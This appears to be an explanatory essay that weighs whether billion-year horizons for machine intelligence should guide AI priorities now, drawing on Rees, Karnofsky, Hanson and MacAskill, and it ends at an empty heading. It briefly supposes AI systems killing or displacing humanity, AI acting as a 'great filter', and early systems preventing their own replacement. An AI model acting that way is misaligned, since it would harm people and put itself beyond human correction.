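# Very long time horizons in arguments about machine intelligence, and whether they should guide priorities today

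## The time scales and the three claims built on them

Some philosophers, astronomers and AI researchers argue that machine intelligence could last for millions or billions of years, and that this prospect should change what people do now. They mostly mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a person, or superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Some critics doubt that anything done today will make a difference after so long. Others accept that it might, but deny that such distant effects should outweigh the needs of people alive today.

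In this debate, a time horizon is how far into the future people count consequences. A budget office may stop after ten years, and the planners of a nuclear waste store after ten thousand. Writers on the long future of machine intelligence look much further ahead, to a far future that usually starts a thousand years or more from now and may last as long as stars shine.

### How long things have lasted and could last

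In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put recorded history at 5,000 years and the age of *Homo sapiens* at more than 200,000. They cite several benchmarks for how much longer the species might last, and these vary widely. The age of the species suggests at least 87,000 more years before natural causes end it. Mammal species last 0.5 to 6 million years on average, and mass extinctions come every 30 to 100 million years. None of these benchmarks applies straightforwardly to humans, because no earlier mammal had technology, which brings both protection against extinction and new ways to go extinct.

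The Sun grows brighter as it ages and will one day make the Earth uninhabitable for people. *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (Schröder and Smith, 2008) estimates that it will brighten by about 10% over the next billion years. Warmth speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air. This reduces the warming but also removes the carbon dioxide that plants need, so land plants will eventually die of either starvation or heat. Most studies before 2024 predicted starvation in roughly a billion years.

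Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, revised that figure. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, as recent data suggest, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and for a time reverses, and plants survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, checked the result by adding seafloor weathering and random swings in volcanic gas. Strong seafloor weathering shortened plants' survival by about 300 million years. The largest volcanic swings they tried ended plant life within 800 million years in 84% of simulations, but with swings they considered more plausible, plants would probably still survive for more than a billion years. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative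 Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model instead of the simpler models behind the earlier estimates. They estimated that plants will survive for 1.35 billion years if weathering is strong and plants need the usual minimum of 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and for 1.87 billion years if weathering is weak and heat kills them.

People also need oxygen. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimated that atmospheric oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. Nobody could breathe air with so little oxygen, so unaided human life would end sooner. The model attributes the loss of oxygen partly to the starvation of plants, which Graham and colleagues think may not happen, so this estimate could also change. A billion years is a reasonable round number for people, though the actual time could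 be much shorter or longer.

Machines don't need air or plants. Digital minds would run on computers, and their experiences, if they have any, might matter morally. Greaves and MacAskill note that such minds could live in a much wider range of environments than biological ones. The lifetimes of stars are a more relevant limit for them. Schröder and Smith put the Sun's age at 4.58 billion years and the end of its long stable phase at 10.0 billion, about 5.4 billion years from now. The Sun will reach its greatest size in 7.59 billion years and swallow the Earth.

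Stars will go on forming for far longer. *A Dying Universe*, a 1996 review by Adams and Laughlin, estimates when galaxies will run out of gas to make new stars. Dividing the gas in a typical disk galaxy by the present rate of star formation gives only 5 to 15 billion years. But the rate drops as the gas thins out, and dying stars return some of their material, so Adams and Laughlin estimate between one trillion and 100 trillion years. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated guide to research on the far future of the universe, calls the length of this era "still very, very uncertain".

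The table puts these figures beside the much shorter human ones. The starting dates for farming, industry and computers are round, conventional ones.

| | Duration | Length if the next billion years were one year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computers | about 80 years so far | 2.5 seconds | from the machines of the mid-1940s |
| Industry | about 250 years so far | 8 seconds | from late eighteenth-century Britain |
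| Writing | about 5,000 years so far | 158 seconds | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Farming | about 12,000 years so far | 6 minutes | from the first crops in south-west Asia |
| *Homo sapiens* | over 200,000 years so far | 1 hour 45 minutes | Greaves and MacAskill |
| A typical mammal species | 0.5 to 6 million years in all | 4 hours to 2 days | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Oxygen above 1% of today's level | about 1.08 billion years to come | 13 months | Ozaki and Reinhard |
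| Land plants | 1.35 to 1.87 billion years to come | 16 to 22 months | Haqq-Misra and Wolf |
| The Sun's stable phase | 10 billion years in all, 5.4 billion to come | 5.4 years to come | Schröder and Smith |
| Normal star formation | 1 to 100 trillion years to come | 1,000 to 100,000 years | Adams and Laughlin |

### A billion years as one year

The scaled lengths come from letting one year stand for a billion years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so each second stands for nearly 32 years. Five thousand years of writing then last 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 31.6 million seconds, or 158 seconds, and 250 years of industry last about 8 seconds. If the scaled year begins now, at midnight on 1 January, writing began a little over two and a half minutes ago.

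These proportions depend on the chosen end point. If the year represents Haqq-Misra and Wolf's 1.87 billion years, writing shrinks to 84 seconds. The proportions also depend on the kind of scale. Adams and Laughlin point out that the present lies very near the beginning of the era of stars on a linear scale, but near the middle on a logarithmic one, where each step multiplies time by ten.

A short period can matter enormously, but its shortness doesn't make it important. The asteroid that wiped out the large dinosaurs probably did most of the killing within a few years, and its effects on animal life have lasted 66 million years. Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices will affect the rest of a life. The comparison works only if people today are making choices of that kind, and living near the start of a long future doesn't show that they are. A scribe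 in Sumer 5,000 years ago was just as near the start of a billion-year future, and few people would say that future depended on him.

Nor is the calendar a forecast. It lays out the time available, and humans or their machines may use very little of it.

### The descriptive, causal and normative claims

Arguments that go from astronomical time scales to advice about AI depend on three claims, which writers often treat as one. The online primer *introduction to longtermism* states that future people matter, that the future could be vast, and that our actions may predictably influence how it goes. The first claim is normative, the second is descriptive, and the third is causal, so each needs its own kind of evidence.

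The descriptive claim about AI is that machine intelligence may last a very long time. The British astronomer Martin Rees offers a version of it in *Deep Time And The Far Future*. He writes that far more time lies ahead than has passed, enough for posthuman evolution, "organic or inorganic", to bring greater changes than those that led from single cells to humans. He expects machine intelligence and genetic modification to make this evolution much faster than Darwinian selection. The figures in the table support the part about available time but have no bearing on how likely any machine civilisation is to survive its own wars and breakdowns.

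A person can take very seriously the descriptive claim that humanity "may" last a very long time and still expect an early end, if they reason with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, explain it with a lottery ticket, where a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. They then assume, as a cautious figure, a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable. That chance alone adds a million years to humanity's expected duration, two hundred times the length of written history. They defend this figure only by saying that more than 99.9% confidence in an earlier end "seems hubristic". If the chance were one in a billion, the same calculation would add a single year.

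The causal claim is that choices made now will still make a difference after all that time. Most choices don't, or their effects can't be traced. Greaves and colleagues picture a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. The ball in the hole illustrates what they call a persistent state. Human extinction is their clearest example, since the chance of humans evolving a second time is tiny. The debate therefore often focuses on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A virus that kills everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Some writers on AI expect the world to enter a persistent state in another way, through lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is largely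 settled.

Long duration does not make the causal claim true. Even if machines last for a billion years, competition among them might favour the same few designs whatever their makers wanted. Two laboratories with opposite aims today would then have indistinguishable successors ten thousand years from now. Long duration may even count against the claim, since every extra century is another chance for events to undo an effect that isn't fully locked in.

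The normative claim is that such lasting differences should change priorities now. This does not follow from their duration alone. A driver who stops to let a stranger cross the road delays him by half a minute, which may change the children he later has and therefore all their descendants. The effect could last as long as humanity does, but it gives the driver no reason to stop more or less often, because she cannot tell which set of descendants would be better. A lasting effect can guide decisions only if someone can foresee whether it will be good or bad. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, accordingly separate the question of whether to accept longtermism from the question of how far anyone can predict and control the far future.

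Longtermism is a normative view with a weak and a strong form. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt define the weak form as the thesis that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, and the strong form as the thesis that it is the key one. A health ministry that held the weak view might prioritise defences against engineered pandemics alongside its cancer and malaria programmes, while one that held the strong view would choose among all its large programmes mainly by their effects centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill restrict their strong version to the most important decisions people face today, and they count everything beyond about a hundred years from now as the far future.

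How bad extinction would be depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, usually those already alive. If an AI system killed everyone, the loss would be the deaths of some eight billion people. An impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if we act in certain ways, so the loss would include every later life that extinction prevented. Greaves and colleagues concede that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad", but reply that AI could also affect how well later generations live if humanity survives. This reply helps against someone who cares about whoever turns out to exist, but does little against someone who counts only people now living.

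Agreeing on which outcome is best does not settle what anyone must do. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with two ponds. You may reasonably refuse to wade into a pond for a child's football, even if fetching it would be best, but you may not refuse to save a drowning child. They argue that work on the long-term future resembles the drowning case, because the benefits are enormous and the personal sacrifice is small. The size of the benefits depends on the causal claim, though, so a reader who doubts that claim has reason to doubt the duty as well.

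### The date of a harm and the duration of its effects

People can also reach conclusions about AI policy without relying on very long time scales. Someone who expects machine civilisation to last only fifty years may still want strict safety rules, because an accident could kill people next year. When a harm strikes is a separate question from how long its consequences last. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone might come within years, and humans could then be absent for a billion years. A cyberattack by AI agents that crippled power grids for a decade could also come soon and be terrible, but it might leave no trace by the year 3000. The loss of land plants to a hotter Sun is very far off.

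The phrase "long-term risk" can refer to how far off a catastrophe is or to how long its consequences last, so it blurs two different objections. A critic who says that an AI catastrophe is too remote to worry about may mean that it won't happen soon, and evidence about the speed of AI progress can address that. She may instead mean that consequences a million years from now should not count for much, and forecasts of AI progress are irrelevant to that objection. Pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later, supports only the second objection. Even at a low annual rate, it reduces the weight of consequences a million years away to almost nothing but barely changes the weight of deaths in the next few years.

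An AI catastrophe also differs from an asteroid strike in what might follow it. The asteroid would leave Earth without intelligence for a very long time, perhaps forever. If AI systems killed or displaced humanity, they might carry on for a billion years, and the catastrophe would then have made the descriptive claim true. People who agree on all the dates and durations could still disagree about how much had been lost, because some would see value in the machines' future and others would see none.

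## Martin Rees on biological intelligence as a brief phase

Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, has argued for many years that biological intelligence is a brief first stage in the history of intelligence. He expects people to build machines that surpass human intelligence, probably within a few centuries, and thinks the descendants of those machines could go on thinking for billions of years. He uses this forecast to guess what extraterrestrial intelligence would be like and to suggest that the present century may be unusually important, though the claim about this century needs premises that the forecast doesn't supply.

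### The premises

Rees (2015) argues in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of brains, and that human brains may already be close to those limits. He writes that computers have no such limits and could develop as dramatically as life did in evolving from single-celled organisms to humans.

The premise about computers is false if taken literally, because computers need energy and no signal inside them can travel faster than light. According to the astronomy site Centauri Dreams, the physicist Frank Wilczek has concluded from this speed limit that a mind whose parts must exchange up-to-date information has to stay small to think fast. A computer as wide as the Earth, running at a billion steps a second, would complete about 42 million steps before a signal could cross it. In an article for the *WorldPost*, Rees wrote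 more carefully that "fewer limits" constrain computers, and his argument needs only this weaker claim.

Rees then contrasts Darwinian selection, which took billions of years to produce people, with engineering, which can redesign a machine in a few years. Cautious forecasters expect machines to take centuries rather than decades to overtake people, but he thinks the difference hardly matters, because a few centuries are less than a millionth of the time ahead. His conclusion is therefore compatible with expecting AGI in 2030 or in 2500.

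Machines would also be better suited to space. They need no air or liquid water. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio add that machines may prefer zero gravity for building very large structures. A voyage of several thousand years would be no obstacle to a machine that doesn't age.

The last premise, that billions of years still lie ahead, is true, but the conclusion also requires machines to survive for much of that time, and Rees says little about why they would. Leaving Earth would at least protect them from the dying Sun.

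The argument is much older than Rees's essays. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, set out most of it in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He wrote that biological evolution needed about 100 million years between significant changes and that machines were making similar strides in decades. To show how well machines suit space, he compared the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, with the Viking landers, which reached Mars for one billion. He concluded that our "intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" would inherit the universe.

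Moravec also argued that people wouldn't stop automating, because a country that did would lose out to richer or better-armed rivals. Its decision would therefore have little effect on the world. He was less successful at predicting dates. Evolution had taken roughly 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and as long again to reach humans. Engineers seemed to be covering comparable steps every thirty years, so he expected "truly smart machines by 2010". Rees's looser timescale of "centuries" avoids that kind of error but makes his forecast harder to test.

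### How Rees's wording has changed

In his early essay *Deep Time And The Far Future*, Rees thought it plausible that humans are not even at the halfway stage of evolution, and he left open whether their successors would be organic. By 2015 he was much firmer. In the title of a short piece that year, he denied that organic intelligence has any long-term future, and in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015) he wrote that inorganic intelligence "will then persist" for billions of years. In a longer chapter of about 2016 for BBVA OpenMind, he called it "inevitable that the long-range future lies with machines", but wrote only that they "could" persist for billions of years, and in the article with Livio that they "might".

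More recently, Manolis Andriotakis of the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini* asked him whether AI would reach the singularity, when machine progress would outrun human understanding or control. Rees dismissed the idea as pure science fiction. He still thought that very clever electronic robots might eventually replace people, but said he didn't know whether any aliens would be biological or electronic.

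These changes of verb matter because the inference about aliens requires that machines usually last, not just that they could.

He has also grown less sure that the machines would be conscious. In 2015 he saw no more reason to call intelligent robots zombies than to call other people zombies. He wrote with Livio that a future of unconscious machines would seem bleak, and he told Andriotakis that consciousness might be confined to beings with biological bodies. Machines could therefore last as long as he forecasts in a future with no conscious beings.

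### What a random observer would find

Life on other planets, if it exists, is unlikely to have evolved on the same timeline as life on Earth. Rees points out that life on a planet around an older star could have had a head start of a billion years or more. An astronomer who detected a technological species would therefore observe it at a roughly random moment in its history. On the website of the SETI League, which supports the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Rees suggests that a biological civilisation may be detectable for a few thousand years and its electronic descendants for far longer.

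Suppose a technological species is biological for 10,000 years and its machines last a billion. Someone observing it at a random time would find the biological phase about once in 100,000 tries. More generally, let B be the length of the biological phase, M the length of the machine phase, and f the share of species that ever produce lasting machines. The chance of finding the biological phase is then B ÷ (B + f × M). The table shows how this chance changes under different assumptions.

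| Biological phase | Share of species that produce lasting machines | Machine phase | Chance of finding the biological phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | all | 1 billion years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | all | 1 billion years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion years | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion years | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 years | all | 100,000 years | 1 in 11 |
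| 10,000 years | all | 1,000 years | 10 in 11 |

The formula doesn't include intelligence. A dim machine that repaired itself for a billion years would count as much as a brilliant one, so Rees's premises about brains and computers matter only as reasons to expect that species will make the change from biology to machines. The result depends mostly on how long the machines last. To last a billion years on average, they would need a hazard rate (the probability of ending in a given year) of about one in a billion. At one in 100,000, they would last 100,000 years on average, and an observer would find biological intelligence once in 11 tries.

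Nobody has observed a machine phase anywhere. The only technological species we know of has had electronic computers for about 80 years, and people still build and repair them. Rees admits in the OpenMind chapter that conjectures about advanced alien life are shaky, and that the firmest guesses come from what has happened on Earth and what might develop from it. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute also reasons from our future to alien life. In The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Jaime Green, he says that if aliens are what we will become, "then the aliens are machines." This inference applies a forecast about our own future to other planets, so it cannot be evidence for that forecast.

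The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests in Orbiter's *What If ET Is an AI?* that the first intelligence we detect could well be a machine. In another passage, quoted in Subjective News Reader's *What if ET is AI* (2018), he writes that such a discovery could suggest a future in which biological life fades away. It would be the first known case of a machine phase, though a single case would be little evidence of how often species reach that phase.

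### The silence of the sky

Long-lived machines ought to be numerous. In *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological*, published in The Conversation, Rees applies his forecast to the Drake equation, a formula from around 1960 that estimates how many civilisations in the Milky Way we could communicate with, based partly on how long each one sends out signals. If one technological species arose every 100,000 years and each lasted 10,000 years, the galaxy would contain an average of 0.1 at any moment, so usually none. If each left machines that lasted a billion years, the galaxy would eventually contain about 10,000 machine civilisations. The rate is invented, but the machine phase multiplies the number by 100,000 whatever the rate is.

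Yet SETI has found nothing. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, since an advanced civilisation could cross the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI makes the puzzle harder, because machines could colonise space more easily than living things. Astronomy (2016) remarks that machine intelligence would need to emerge only once to start a galactic civilisation.

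Rees and Livio reply that long-lived machines might not be expansionist. Natural selection rewarded aggression in our ancestors, but Rees and Livio expect posthuman evolution to work by design, so machines could live quietly for a billion years. Moravec's essay gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that the societies that can sustain the fastest expansion will eventually dominate. Machines that copied themselves would come to outnumber machines that didn't, even if every copy were designed. It also wouldn't be enough for most machines to be quiet. If each of the 10,000 civilisations independently had a 99.9% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000.

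The inference about detection is also weaker if machines are quiet. The observer calculation is based on how long civilisations last, but astronomers can find one only while it produces signs they can detect. If machines were 100,000 times harder to detect than a biological civilisation, a first detection would be equally likely to be of either kind, despite the machines' billion years. Rees could answer that machines might leak signals by accident, and he does expect a first signal to be a by-product or a malfunction. He would still need to estimate how often that happens.

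AI might instead end civilisations early. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) reports a proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that advanced AI acts as a "great filter", an obstacle that stops most civilisations from lasting. A LessWrong comment, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, objects that an AI which destroyed its makers should still be visible to us, unless every such AI also destroyed itself or chose not to expand. Garrett's proposal is therefore strongest if the makers and their machines disappear together, as they might in a war fought with AI weapons.

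The silence is some evidence against a galaxy full of conspicuous, long-lived machines. It is much weaker evidence about whether machines from Earth would last. If life hardly ever begins, or hardly ever produces animals with brains, the sky would be silent however durable machines are. Rees concludes in The Conversation that nobody can tell whether the silence means that advanced civilisations are absent or that they prefer not to be heard.

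### Is the change inevitable?

Several writers treat machine intelligence as the next stage of evolution. Green describes the "Intelligence principle" of the historian of astronomy Steven Dick, which holds that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or fail to at its peril. Over very long periods, Dick expects this to produce a universe in which most intelligence is no longer biological. Green objects that Dick calls this process cultural evolution but describes only technology, and that a society might also advance through its arts or by learning to care well for all its members. Dick's principle and Moravec's argument about rival countries share another weakness. Competition can force a society to adopt smarter machines, but a single world power, or a machine that had defeated its competitors, would no longer face that pressure.

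Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google describe AI in evolutionary terms. *AI Is Evolving*, their 2025 essay in Noema, argues that computing existed in nature long before anyone built a computer, and that brains are one example of it. According to Noema's *The Prospect of ‘More Than Human’ Intelligence*, they expect AI to develop from imitating neural computation to general and finally collective intelligence. Like Rees, they place AI in a long history, but their account would allow brains and machines to exist side by side indefinitely, while Rees goes further and claims that biology is a brief phase.

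Scharf (2016) explains that if all life ends up as machines, this would account for the silence, since we might not recognise such advanced machines if we saw them. He then questions whether living things must keep getting smarter. According to the blog Afflictor, which quotes the essay at length, he thinks intelligence might settle into a stable hive mind, or people might turn away from machines towards "a quieter but more efficient, organic existence."

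Brains do have an advantage in energy efficiency. In the OpenMind chapter, Rees estimated that the computer that beat a human champion at Go in 2016 used several hundred kilowatts, while a brain uses about 30 watts. At 300 kilowatts, the machine would have used 10,000 times as much power as a brain. But that gap reflects the hardware of one decade, and a billion years is plenty of time to close it.

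Scharf disagrees with Rees less than he first appears to. He told Green that it makes sense to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years, and that biology is too vulnerable to radiation for interstellar travel. But he sees a machine era as only one path life could follow. In the observer calculation, this is a doubt about f, which would have to be very small to reverse the result if M stayed at a billion years.

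Kelly (2017) argued more broadly in *WIRED* that forecasts of a superhuman AI takeover rest on five assumptions that lack evidence. AI systems have since improved so much that there is now far better evidence for Rees's expectation that machines will match people at intellectual work. There is still no comparable evidence about how long a machine civilisation would survive.

### From the forecast to the present century

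In his *WorldPost* article, Rees writes that this century "may be a defining era" because humans could start the transition to electronic and potentially immortal beings, or their follies could "foreclose this immense future potential". The OpenMind chapter adds that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this is the first in which one species can determine the planet's future.

Rees argues for part of this. He fears that advanced biotechnology will put the means of mass killing within reach of many people, and extinction would be permanent. He also thinks that pioneers may have bases beyond Earth by 2100, and that self-sustaining communities there would let advanced life survive the worst catastrophe on Earth. These claims describe a dangerous interval between gaining the power to destroy ourselves and spreading out enough to survive its use. The interval might last much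 longer than a century, since nobody has yet built a settlement that can manage without supplies from Earth. If extinction could prevent the machine future, that future is not inevitable. Rees accepts this elsewhere in the chapter, where he writes that the posthuman era beckons only "if humans avoid self-destruction".

Rees offers no comparable argument that choices made now will affect what the machine future is like. He writes that we cannot predict what inscrutable goals might drive posthumans. His premise about fast evolution makes the problem worse, because machines that redesigned themselves for a billion years might lose everything their first makers gave them unless something locked it in early.

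His practical conclusion is more modest and does not depend on such a long future. Rees helped to found a research centre at Cambridge on catastrophic risks, and he says that such groups will have justified their existence if they reduce the probability of catastrophe by one part in 1,000. If he means 0.1 percentage points, that reduction would save eight million lives in expectation for a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the figure depends on how large that risk is. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, reports that Rees once gave humanity even odds of surviving the century. If the other 50% were entirely a risk of extinction, reducing it by a thousandth would still save four million lives in expectation.

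The philosopher Huw Price applied the idea to AI in *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, a 2016 essay in Aeon. He cites Rees for the claim that choices made this century might have consequences for the whole galaxy. He expects our grandchildren, or theirs, to live in an era that is "more Machinocene than Anthropocene". The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age in which humans dominate the Earth's environment, and in the Machinocene machines would take over that role. Price was academic director of the Cambridge centre that Rees co-founded, so his essay is not independent support for the claim about the galaxy.

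Price argues for acting now because the transition will happen only once. He writes that we need to "nail it the first time round", because we won't get another chance unless some calamity ends our technology and leaves survivors to start over. Having only one chance makes mistakes harder to correct, but it doesn't show that early choices determine the outcome. The world's navies also changed from sail to steam only once, and no admiral's decision in the 1840s determines how ships work today. Price would need to show that AI is different, perhaps because the first very capable systems could prevent anyone from replacing them.

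Price distinguishes between making AI safe and deciding where it should lead, using an image from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. If humanity were leaving for space in a fleet of giant ships, the passengers would want sound ships and enough food, but they would also want to know where the fleet was going. Price concedes that we are "still largely ignorant" about which destinations are better and how to steer towards them. That ignorance is a good reason to study the question before the ships leave. But Price doesn't argue that people today can set a course that machines would still be following a million years later. He relies on Rees for that, and Rees doesn't argue for it either.

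## Holden Karnofsky on whether this century is the most important in history

Neither Rees nor Price explains why the present century, rather than a later one, should decide what a machine future is like. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, offered an explanation in a 2021 series of essays on "the most important century". He starts from economic growth, which is far faster now than in almost all of history and can't stay this fast for long by historical standards. He argues that AI could soon make growth faster still, until the world nears the limits of technology and settles into a lasting state. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he describes the result as a very stable civilisation that is able to expand across the galaxy.

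### How long 2% growth can last

The richest economies grow by about 2% a year, which doubles their size every 35 years. The world can't have grown at that rate for long. World output is now roughly $100 trillion a year. If it had always grown by 2%, the world would have produced about $250,000 worth of goods in 1026, less than a tenth of a cent per person.

Such growth also can't go on for long. After 8,200 years at 2% a year, the economy would be 1.02^8,200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10^70. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the Milky Way. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, and gets about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's. This comparison understates the problem, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across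 and nobody could reach most of it in 8,200 years. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2009.

The same calculation works for other growth rates.

| Growth | Doubling time | Time until the economy is 3 × 10^70 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 162,000 years |
| 1% a year | 70 years | 16,300 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,200 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 4,700 years |
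| 100% a year | 1 year | 234 years |
| 100% a month | 1 month | 20 years |

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses an obvious objection, that economies produce value and value need not use up matter. A better song, for example, takes no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky had already granted in the first essay that people might somehow get that much value from each atom, but only through a far more radical change than any in history. A commenter on the forum copy of *This Can't Go On* reports that he and a co-author derived limits from physics even for growth far slower than 2%. Energy may run short sooner than matter. Karnofsky cites an estimate that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would require the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years.

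So growth must eventually slow, unless value can become almost independent of matter and energy. The calculation doesn't show when. Growth could slow gradually over several thousand years, and at 0.1% a year it could continue for longer than most of the history of our species. Karnofsky infers only that this is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be 1 in 82.

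In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky quotes the common reaction: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" He replies that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the present growth rate has only just begun. Such an observer would find our era strange, but 8,000 years would look like an instant to her, and she would have no reason yet to single out the twenty-first century from the eighty centuries around it.

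### Why growth might accelerate first

Karnofsky sees three ways for the present rate of economic growth to end: stagnation, collapse, or an explosion in which the economy doubles every year or faster until it nears its limits. He thinks an explosion would fit the historical trend. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on the economist Brad De Long's estimates, lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next took 600. By 1975 a doubling took 15 years. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to such data, and it reaches infinite output this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean that growth would hit whatever the real limits are.

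The same list contains evidence against him, because the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years and the next one took longer. Growth has not accelerated for about half a century. Roodman replies in his article for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he admits nobody can be sure this one will.

AI matters to the argument because it could restore a feedback loop that may explain both the past acceleration in growth and the later slowdown. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do researchers' work, society could again turn output into more ideas, this time by building more computers. Without some such technology, the long-run trend gives little reason to expect explosive growth.

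### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years and divides the same history into three periods, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under foraging and every 900 years under farming. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time under industry at about 15 years over the past century and expects it to settle at about six years.

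Each growth mode multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. At 15 years per doubling, industry would need 120 to 135 years to do the same, so if the pattern holds, its successor could come fairly soon. A mode 60 times faster than the present one would double output every three months, and one 150 times faster than the six-year rate would double it every two weeks. Hanson wrote in 2000 that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted that the change would take less than five years and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

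He was right to say "weakly". The pattern rests on two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". De Long used population estimates to extend ordinary output statistics backwards, and Hanson then changed the prehistoric population figures, as he explains in an earlier version of the paper. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that its own conclusions about growth don't seem sensitive to those figures. But small errors can greatly change estimated growth rates. Suppose the estimates show output doubling between the years 1 and 1000. If the estimate for the year 1 is twice the true figure, output really doubled every 500 years. If it is half the true figure, output didn't grow at all. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had built his own growth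 model judged "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to ordinary argument.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to ask whether an even faster mode of growth could follow. That paper gives him some support for expecting a sudden change. But its fitted curves don't identify what would cause the change, and they aren't evidence about whether the new economy's first decades would determine anything about the next million years.

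### MacAskill's objection

William MacAskill, who made the case for strong longtermism with Greaves, thinks people should be very suspicious of the idea that their own century is the decisive one. To decide whether altruists should act now or save, MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, defines how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing it. At a 5% real return, a fund would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

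If humanity lasts a million years, one of its 10,000 centuries must be the most influential. For someone who knows nothing that distinguishes her century from the others, the chance that it is hers is 1 in 10,000. In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill used longer futures and got 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

Only very good evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Raising a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 1,100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3. He also points out that people in many eras had impressive reasons to think their own time was decisive. Around 2,200 years ago, the Chinese minister Li Si urged his king to unify the world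 because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." If people in even one of the past hundred centuries had such reasons and were wrong, then having such reasons now raises the odds by a factor of 100 at most, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

MacAskill therefore thinks an argument that we live at the most important time ever is more likely to contain a mistake than to be right, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. In 2019 he put the probability that we do live at such a time at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

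MacAskill's other argument is that people in later centuries will probably use our money better than we can, because knowledge has improved and should keep improving. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last, so MacAskill would rather that person had left his money to us than tried to improve the far future himself. Even in 1990, hardly anyone knew about the risks from AI.

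### The dependence of later centuries on earlier ones

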